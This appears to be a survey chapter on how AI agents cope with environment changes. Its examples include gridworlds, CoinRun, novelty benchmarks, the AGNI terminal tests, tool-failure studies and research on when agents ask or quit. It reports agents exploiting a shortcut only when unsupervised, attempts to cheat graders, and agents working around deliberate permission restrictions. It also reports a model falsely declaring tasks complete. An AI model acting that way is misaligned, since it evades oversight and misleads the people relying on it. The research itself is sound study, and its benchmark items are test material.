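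A benchmark can lose its distribution shift even if its test questions stay secret. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this happened to the foundation's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The official test puzzles are private, and no two are alike. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles closely resemble some of the training data.

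The foundation believes that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. It cites reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 on a puzzle that the testers had presented as arrays of digits. The model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the color code that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt gave neither the code nor the benchmark's name. That shows familiarity with the format but leaves open how much of the model's score depended on it. The foundation advises making private test sets differ in kind from any public examples, instead of drawing both from the same pool.

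A date split helps only partly, because models can answer some questions drawn from pages newer than their training data, as with DeclineCraft. Designers can also keep the task the same and change its environment at test time, as with the read-only directory. Researchers have begun to do this systematically with terminal tasks. The idea is older in games, where a designer can invent both the training environment and the one that replaces it.

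### Lava that moves and coins that nobody wants

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses very small environments, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Leike and colleagues gave every environment a reward function $R$, from which the agent learns, and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent.

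In some of the environments, the reward function $R$ differs from the hidden function $R^*$. One environment has a shortcut across a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes and takes 30 points from the agent for using the shortcut. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, but $R^*$ subtracts the 30 points either way. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away, which maximizes $R$ but does badly on $R^*$.

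In the distribution-shift environment, $R$ and $R^*$ are identical, but the map changes after training. The agent has to cross a lake of lava on a narrow bridge. It trains for a million steps on a single map, then faces a test map where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. On the test map, Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

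The researchers deliberately used only one training map, because training on many lava maps would have made the test map a familiar kind. With a single map, though, agents could get the highest score by memorizing a series of moves, so training gave them no reason to pay attention to the lava. Leike and colleagues name two strategies that would succeed on the test map: watching for the lava and steering around it, or always taking the path that stays farthest from it. An agent using the second strategy would pass without detecting that anything had changed.

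CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past pits and enemies to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right end of the level. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on that version and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still cleared the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only if it lay in their way. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agents had learned something closer to "go right".

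Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent after a shift but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They also found it in other games. In one, agents had to collect keys to open chests and trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected more keys than there were chests to open.

The agents in the two games failed in different ways. The lava agents became incompetent, and a monitor for erratic movement could have detected the failure. The CoinRun agents looked as capable as ever, so a designer who measured only how well they moved would have seen no problem. The shift was also visible on the screen, but nothing in the reward had ever made the coin's position matter.

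### Measuring the recovery

The lava and coin tests freeze the agent after training and record whether it fails. Other environments let the agent continue after the change and measure how fast it recovers. Much of this work comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a program of the American defense research agency DARPA. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the program's standard trial. An agent plays a series of normal tasks, then the world changes at a point the agent can't predict, and the change remains in every later task. The agent has to keep solving tasks and may also have to report when it thinks the change happened.

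*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a toolkit for adding novelties to grid games with doors, keys and lava. In the paper, a novelty is any sudden change in how the world works, even if the agent's old strategy still works. Object novelties change things in the world, and action novelties change what the agent's commands do. Either kind can make the shortest solution longer, leave its length the same, or make a shorter one possible.

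| | Solution gets longer | Same length | Solution gets shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object novelty | The door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Action novelty | The agent has to give the pick-up command twice | The agent can handle blue objects but no longer yellow ones | Each forward step covers two cells |

The agent can detect these changes only by running into them. The yellow key looks the same as before but no longer opens the door.

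Balloch and colleagues propose four measures: the old strategy's score just after the change, compared with an agent that moves at random; the score after one episode in the changed world; the number of steps until performance levels off; and the level it reaches. They tested these measures on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in an environment with two keys and one door. The agent trained for 500,000 steps with one key working, and then only the other key worked. Its old strategy now scored 0.05, barely better than random movement, which scored 0. After one episode it scored 0.22, and it needed about 300,000 more steps to level off at 0.8, below its earlier performance. The agent could adapt only by continuing to learn from the reward, so it spent most of those steps unlearning its old strategy.

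Changes that open a shortcut are the most interesting for studying whether agents notice change, because they never make the agent fail. When lava becomes safe, the old route around it still works and earns the same reward, so only an agent that occasionally tests what it believes it already knows will discover the change. In later experiments reported in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) found that some exploration methods discovered the shortcut and others never did. Dreamer, an agent that learns a predictive model of its world and practices inside it, also never found the safe lava, but it was the fastest of three agents to adapt when the keys swapped and tied for fastest when harmless lava became dangerous. How agents rank on one type of change is therefore a poor guide to how they rank on another.

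NovPhy adds people to the comparison. Gamage and colleagues used a research version of the game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They applied eight changes to each of five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, with one change for each level of the novelty hierarchy that a SAIL-ON working group had drawn up. Eleven programs and 47 inexperienced volunteers played the game. The percentages below are the share of tasks that players solved late in a trial, after they had time to adapt.

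| Level | What changes | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new color | 95% | 80% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Actions | An updraft gets stronger | 78% | 63% |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Environments | Gravity points upward | 92% | 3% |
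| Goals | The updraft turns into a downdraft | 78% | 54% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% |

"Late" means the last two of four changed tasks for people and the last 20 of 40 for programs, so the programs had far more practice. The seven programs that could learn also received a signal when the change occurred.

The zeros need explaining, because moving the slingshot to the other side of the screen is about the easiest change for a person to handle. The learning programs aimed with a built-in trajectory planner designed for the usual slingshot position and gravity. They could pick a different target but couldn't correct the planner. Under inverted gravity, the best of the eleven programs scored only 3%. It released its birds at random points, so it could produce shots that the planner ruled out. These scores therefore reflect the actions available to the programs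 more than their ability to reason about a new situation.

People were also far better at reporting the change. They did so correctly in 96% of trials, usually on the first changed task, compared with about 45% for the best program. The set-up exaggerates this gap. A trial counts as correct only if the player reports the change after it happens and raises no false alarm before. People saw one to four normal tasks first, while programs saw one to forty. If every number of normal tasks is equally likely, a player that raises a false alarm on 5% of normal tasks and never misses the real change would get about 88% of the human trials right but only about 41% of the programs' trials.

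Gamage and colleagues designed every changed task so that the normal solution fails, which guarantees that a player who succeeds has adapted. They acknowledge that this also makes the change easy to detect, since a program only has to check whether its usual shot has stopped working. Testing whether an agent notices a change *before* it causes a failure requires separate trials in which the old solution still works.

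### Games without instructions

The programs in these studies learned one game from scratch or followed rules people had written for it. Current language models start with knowledge of thousands of games and can reason about a new one between moves. The best-known recent test of what they do in an unfamiliar interactive world is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

Each of its environments is a small turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The agent has at most five keys, an undo command and the ability to select a cell, and is not told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity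 and symmetry. They also check that each game is different enough from the others. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate programs would be, the games are too similar. A million steps of random play must not get past any level after the tutorial.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. An agent therefore scores best by choosing the most informative moves and reasoning carefully about the results, so the score rewards reducing epistemic uncertainty.

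Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to the maximum within months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that the winner of a preview contest on three private games in summer 2025 scored 12.58%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that at the full release, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%.

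These top scores depend on the software around the model, called the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of two settings on GPT-5.6. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other compressed long histories so they would still fit. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted the settings as fair because they are general-purpose and open to every customer. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

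ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, an adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The standard-harness scores for the three newer models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
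| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

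## Changing the software environment under a language-model agent

Everything in an ARC-AGI-3 game is new, so an agent has good reason to explore from the first move. Work at a terminal is mostly familiar, which makes it easy to miss the one thing that has changed. An agent that has always been able to write to its working directory will usually write there without checking. A designer who wants to test how an agent copes when such an assumption fails must first find out what the agent assumes, because the task's instruction doesn't list those assumptions.

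### From a successful run to a broken assumption

A terminal task usually has many solutions, so a change picked at random may affect nothing the agent uses, have a trivial workaround, or make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues' pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), avoids this by starting from successful runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does all the steps that need a language model.

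1. *Record successful runs.* GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. *Extract the assumptions.* The model reads the task, its worked solution and the eight runs, and lists what the solutions relied on that the instruction never promised. For each assumption, it cites evidence from the runs.
3. *Propose changes that would break an assumption.* These can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the system responds to its commands. The model drafts five candidates for each of these categories that suits the task, and AGNI removes near-duplicates and weak candidates.
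4. *Build the changed environment.* The model edits the environment and writes a new solution that works there. The instruction and the standard for success stay the same, and nothing in the files may hint at the change.
5. *Check the result.* The new solution must pass and the old one must fail. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts without being told of the change, and at least one must pass. Every attempt that passes must show the agent dealing with the change. AGNI discards the task if any attempt tries to cheat the grader, even unsuccessfully.

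In the earlier read-only directory example, the change breaks the assumption that the agent can write to /workspace. If the old solution had saved its output elsewhere, it would still have passed, and AGNI would have rejected the change as irrelevant.

Many of the changes are harder to recognize than this one. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Hidden change | How a successful run got past it |
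|---|---|---|
| Start a server in the background | The usual launch command, nohup, refuses to start servers | Launched the server without nohup |
| Count errors and warnings in log files | The files use another text encoding, so ordinary searches find nothing | Decoded the files before counting |
| Repair Python's package installer | A setting stops the installer from looking up packages | Found the setting and removed it |
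| Restore lost edits to a website | The version-control program Git reapplies an old decision to keep the outdated text | Compared the text with the request and retrieved the right version |

The changed log files produce no error message. In one run, GPT-5.5 got zero for every count, treated this as suspicious and repeated its searches, but then reported that the words were absent. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the counts right.

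### How much success falls

Singh and colleagues test each agent on three versions of a task: the original, the changed one, and a "disclosed" version whose instruction describes the change without suggesting what to do about it. With $P$ for the success rate on each version, their measures are

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

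If an agent succeeds on 90% of original tasks, 60% of changed tasks, and 81% of changed tasks when the change is disclosed, its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 21/30, or 70%.

The evaluation used 345 pairs of original and changed tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each version five times. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

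| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
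| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets, but some scores fell far more than others. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points behind it on the changed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from more than seven points behind GPT-5.5 to nearly level with it. A designer who ranked these models by their original scores would get the order wrong for environments that change.

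The gap can make a weak model look more robust than it is, because a weak model has fewer successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps, at about 14 and 12 points, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes while Kimi-2.6 lost only a sixth.

AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a known solution, and its instructions call for changes that would lower a weaker agent's success rate, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary software updates break agents. The comparison between models is more informative, although GPT-5.5's scores are helped by the requirement that it could solve every task before and after the change, and hurt by changes that target its own habits. The other models commonly shared those habits. Between 91% and 99% of their runs on changed tasks used the altered tool or file, and at most 2.7% of their successful runs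 avoided it.

More reasoning helped some models. Moving GPT-5.4-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised its success on changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, a gain more than twice as large as the one on the original tasks. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points on changed tasks, though its gap remained almost 49 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort (74.7%) and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

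Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The rest of the gap comes from tasks that are harder in the changed environment even when the agent has a description of the change. Disclosure alerts agents to the change and also spares them the work of tracing an odd result to its cause, so the 71.7% does not show that agents mostly fail to notice changes. In the records of individual runs, many agents appear to fail at tracing the cause.

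### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks and mark how far each agent got. An agent *recognized* the change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, *diagnosed* it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revised* its strategy if a new approach got past the obstacle.

| Share of runs reaching each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
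|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized a problem about equally often. In the runs where they did, GPT-5.5 nearly always cleared it, while Grok-4.20 failed to about 40% of the time.

Part of the difference is that Grok-4.20 more often repeated what had just failed. It did so at least once in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5, and 45% of its repeats were immediately followed by another. Kimi-2.6 repeated a failed approach in 18% of runs, but only 6% of its repeats were followed by another. Some models gave up early instead. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of its runs.

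Agents completed more tasks when they diagnosed the problem before revising their strategy. Grok-4.20 completed 64% of tasks when it did this, compared with 20% when it revised its strategy without a diagnosis. All seven models show the same pattern, and GPT-5.5 completed 96% of tasks with a diagnosis and 68% without one. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success, because obvious faults are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

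The difference between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 may also come partly from their settings, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning turned off. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran with reasoning turned off and lost a smaller share of its successes on Endless Terminals than any other model.

### Choosing the disturbances in advance

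Most tests of this kind apply a fixed list of disturbances, such as missing tools, changed interfaces or unreliable outputs, to many tasks. Singh and colleagues don't use a fixed list because it can miss the assumptions that matter for a particular solution. But a fixed list lets a designer vary one property of a fault at a time and see which property makes the fault hard to handle.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) change the software environment by making tools fail in a test called ToolMaze. Agents carry out errands through 270 simulated tools that, for example, check the weather or book a flight. A faulty tool either reports an error or returns wrong data in the correct format, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault either disappears when the agent retries or is permanent. Each of 400 tasks appears once without a fault and once with each of the four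 combinations of fault type and persistence, which makes 2,000 cases. Every model gets the same faulty response in a given case.

The table shows how often agents recovered, averaged over nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| | Fault disappears on a second try | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reports an error | 81% | 38% |
| Tool returns wrong data | 28% | 18% |

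Recovery is about 37 points lower on average when the tool returns wrong data. An error message shows that something has failed, but an agent will notice a problem like a negative stock count only if it checks whether the number makes sense. The table also shows that repeating a failed call is the right response to a temporary fault but useless against a permanent one, so the agent has to work out which it is facing.

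The warning made a large difference to some models. When a tool returned wrong data once, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks without the warning and 43% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 28%. Both completed more than 70% of tasks when nothing was wrong. The warning didn't specify which tool would fail or how, so these models must have been able to check the data to some extent but rarely did so unless warned.

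Larger models didn't recover much better. Among the six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on undisturbed tasks but only 5 in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a distinct skill that doesn't come automatically with scale. However, six models from four developers are weak evidence for a trend, since the models also differ in training.

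Noise can also come from the user. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider users who are vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details, along with tools that fail or return incomplete, misleading or padded results. They measure the difference in success on the same tasks with and without noise, which is essentially the adaptation gap, and use it to decide when to make training harder. Before any such training, the open model Qwen3-32B completed 49% of retail customer-service tasks without noise and 31% with it. In telecoms, where it did badly even without noise, its success rate fell only from 29% to 27%.

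Their results also show that an agent that takes more steps isn't necessarily adapting, so step counts are hard to interpret without knowing what the steps were for. On the retail tasks, the smaller Qwen3-8B made about 7 tool calls per conversation without noise and 14 with it, but its success rate fell from 35% to 24%. On AGNI's tasks, however, the models that adapted best also added the most turns, around two on average.

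The faults on a fixed list also become familiar to agents once developers train on them, as may have happened with the first ARC puzzles. AGNI can produce new changes for each task, but a developer could train on its output, as Singh and colleagues do with 4,000 pairs. A high score after such training might reflect either a general habit of checking or familiarity with the kinds of change GPT-5.5 tends to generate.

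### A clue that makes the task easier

Every change described so far obstructs the agent, so the agent will usually discover it by failing. In a harder case from the game studies, lava became harmless and opened a shortcut that an agent could miss without losing a point. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, created a similar case for language-model agents by leaving the complete solution to a task in the environment. On Terminal-Bench, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the working directory, and on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, it was available through a command whose help text included the phrase "returns the complete solution to this task".

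On Terminal-Bench, three models came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened, ran or otherwise used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B saw the help text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. On SWE-Bench, the set of real software problems, a clearer filename didn't increase use. The model used SOLUTION.sh in 8% of runs and SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7%.

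An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, because it could be a trap or using it could be cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another model, GLM-4.7, to review the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution and didn't use it. It flagged no cases in which an agent suspected a trap, and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. Mostly the agents didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. This is decent evidence against deliberate avoidance, but it can't rule out an unstated habit, learned in training, of ignoring answer files. Low use of a planted solution is therefore weaker evidence of inattention than failure to question a log file that appears to contain no errors.

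Experiments that changed the agent's circumstances are more useful to a designer. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% of runs. Adding a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench raised the model's success rate but cut its use of the solution from 17% to 11%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing, whereas one with only a command line has to look around first. If so, better tools can make an agent less likely to notice the unexpected.

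Instructing the agent to investigate every file it discovers before proceeding raised its use of the planted solution from 23% with the basic prompt to 37%. The instruction also helped when there was no solution to find, raising success on the original Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%.

### One change, one model behind the test, and no credit for stopping

AGNI breaks one assumption per task, while a real software upgrade can break several at once. If an agent clears a single obstacle in 78% of runs and its successes are independent, it clears all of three such obstacles in 47% of runs. Related changes could be easier than that, because one diagnosis may explain them all, or harder, because one fault can hide another. Singh and colleagues say their results don't establish that agents adapt reliably to multiple changes, in very long tasks, or in open-ended use.

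GPT-5.5 is also used in nearly every part of the test. It solves the original tasks, invents the changes, builds the new environments and judges whether agents adapted. A program decides whether each run succeeded, so the success rates don't depend on GPT-5.5's judgment, but the choice of tasks and the diagnosis figures do. The test leaves out any change that GPT-5.5 couldn't overcome in eight attempts, so it doesn't cover changes that would completely defeat the strongest of the seven models. GPT-5.5 also rated how plausible the changes were as real events, giving 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. This is reassuring, but ratings from system administrators would be stronger evidence.

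The most serious limit for rewarding caution, shared by terminal graders, is that an agent earns nothing for stopping to report the read-only directory. Yet people often make directories read-only on purpose. AGNI's instructions to GPT-5.5 treat a permission barrier as something to inspect and correct, and the server task rewards an agent that reads "Operation not permitted" and launches the server another way. This is resourceful in a test container, but on a company's machine it might mean overriding a deliberate restriction, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they measure adaptation, not safety, and suggest that future environments could test whether agents respect access boundaries.

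In ToolMaze, a quarter of the tasks have only one possible route. If a tool on that route fails permanently, the agent succeeds by abandoning the task and explaining why. Agents given the standard prompt are told to complete every part of the request, while agents given the prompt with the warning are told to stop and report any step that no available tool can accomplish. Some of the improvement from the warning may therefore come from permission to stop rather than greater alertness to faults.

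## Asking for help, stopping and the cost of mistakes

An agent will learn to stop or ask when it encounters a read-only directory only if doing so scores better than continuing. How large a penalty for mistakes this requires depends on the penalty for asking a question.

### When to ask

Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of completing a task on its own. Success earns 1 point and failure costs $H$. The agent can instead ask a person, which costs $c$ but ensures success. Acting alone has an expected score of $p - (1-p)H$, and asking earns $1 - c$. Asking is better when

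$$p - (1-p)H < 1 - c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{1+H}.$$

The table gives the thresholds when asking a question subtracts a fifth of the reward for a success ($c = 0.2$). The last column is for an agent that can only act or stop, where stopping earns 0. The thresholds in that column are the same as the correctness thresholds for abstention in question answering.

| Cost of failure $H$ | Ask if $p$ is below | With nobody to ask, stop if $p$ is below |
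|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

At $H = 9$, an agent that is 95% sure of success expects 0.5 points from acting, 0 from stopping and 0.8 from asking. Unlike stopping, asking still gets the task done, so an agent should often ask even when it is far too confident to stop.

The penalty for asking a question matters as much as the penalty for failure. If there is no penalty for asking, the best policy is to ask about every task. If the penalty is greater than the task is worth ($c > 1$), stopping is better than asking.

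Helpers also make mistakes. If help leads to success with probability $s$, the threshold becomes $s - c/(1+H)$. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the threshold at $H = 9$ falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The agent also needs a usable estimate of $p$, which is hard to get after a distribution shift.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the right end of the level ran past it when it was placed elsewhere. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent consult an expert, a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places and stood in for a human supervisor. At every step, the first agent could play its own move or request one from the expert. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other outcome, including a collision with a monster, earned 0.

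The researchers did not set a penalty for requesting help, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, they plotted the average score against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. A designer who knows what a supervisor's time is worth in their application can use the curve to find the point where further requests stop being worthwhile.

Five of their rules used the agent's own action probabilities. One had the agent ask for help whenever its most probable action had a probability below a cutoff. Over 1,000 levels, the agent scored higher with each of the five rules than without help. However, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin.

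The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal observations look like and flags the rest. It did better than the five rules, but no method beat an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because some came early in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

Two decision-makers were trained on the test levels, which a real designer could rarely do, to see how much better a rule could perform. Both scored far higher than every other method, and higher than the expert playing alone. One saw the screen, and it asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal representation of the screen, and it learned to ask for help near ledges, whether or not the coin was present.

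Trinh and colleagues infer that the first agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. This is plausible, because the agent could earn full reward in training just by running right. It would also explain why the agent's own uncertainty was a poor guide to when it needed help.

Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which a request gives the expert control for the rest of the level. For comparison, one agent decides at random at the start of each level whether to ask. If it asks in a share $a$ of levels, its average return is

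$$(1-a)\,R_{\text{agent}} + a\,R_{\text{expert}},$$

which is a straight line from the agent's own average to the expert's. A rule for asking is useful only if its curve rises above this line.

The two best rules, MaxProb and Heuristic, were simple and had only moderate success. MaxProb triggers a request for help when the highest action probability falls below a cutoff. Heuristic triggers one with a fixed probability at every step, much like the random baseline of 2024. SVDD and an ensemble (a group of networks whose disagreement serves as a warning) did no better than the straight line.

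Heuristic is more likely to trigger a request for help the longer a level lasts. With a probability of 0.5% per step, it triggers a request in 22% of levels that would end after 50 steps and 92% of those that would last 500. In long levels, the agent has likely missed the coin.

Plaut points out that this rule works only because the wrong goal does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that runs to the wall loses some time, and the expert can still take over. If reaching the wall were harmful, a timer would often go off too late. Plaut suggests a version of the game where the agent dies on reaching the wrong goal.

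Such a change would make late requests useless, but it wouldn't raise $H$ by itself, since dying and running out of time both earn 0. A designer could also subtract points for failure. An earlier study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), used a version of CoinRun that gave 5 points for the coin and −5 for hitting an obstacle or running out of time, which corresponds to $H = 1$.

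### Quitting a risky task

ToolEmu is a test in which a language model simulates the tools, so an agent can try to move money or unlock a door without real consequences. It has 144 tasks and 36 sets of tools, and each instruction is harmless but leaves out something important. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on it with three prompts.

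The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. A "simple" prompt told the agent it could quit at any time. A "specified" prompt told it that it must quit in certain situations, such as when it needed more information to act safely, but not to quit if it could first learn more through safe actions.

In one task, a user wants to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the baseline prompt, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. With the simple prompt, it noted the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the specified prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

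Another language model graded every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A run gets 3 for safety if the agent takes no risky action, and 0 if its actions are likely to cause severe harm, such as a loss of more than $1,000. On average, the specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, while the simple prompt raised safety by 0.17. The table compares the baseline with the specified prompt.

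| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents could abandon a quarter of their tasks and remain almost as helpful because they mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Helpfulness was also low to begin with. The average baseline score was 1.0, which the grading instructions define as "some small chance" that the agent accomplished what the user wanted. The same instructions give credit for a necessary question with a clear explanation, so an agent that stops and asks about the two Bitcoin addresses can still earn points.

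A model that quits more often also doesn't necessarily handle tasks better. With the specified prompt, GPT-5 quit far fewer tasks than Claude 4 Sonnet but was nearly as safe and almost twice as helpful.

Plaut acknowledges that the study lacks an important control. The specified prompt tells agents both to think about safety and to quit, so the improvement might come from the emphasis on safety alone. The researchers plan to add a prompt that stresses safety without mentioning quitting.

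Based on the published figures, quitting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Quitting a task can raise its safety score by at most 3 points. Llama 3.3 70B quit three of its 144 tasks, which could raise its average by at most 0.06, but its average rose by 0.12. The rest must have come from a change in its behavior on other tasks or from chance. Claude 4 Sonnet quit so many tasks that quitting could account for its entire gain.

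### Asking about incomplete instructions

When an agent quits in ToolEmu, the run ends and the agent's question goes unanswered. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents ask about missing information, and some of them provide answers to the agents' questions.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from programming and database tasks that leading models can usually solve, removing or obscuring three to five necessary details in each. One of the 300 tasks requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies a detail if the question targets it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

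Many of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of questions that target a gap and the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Suppose each useful question resolves one gap. An agent that asks $n$ questions and resolves $h$ of the $k$ gaps then scores

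$$F = \frac{2h}{n+k}.$$

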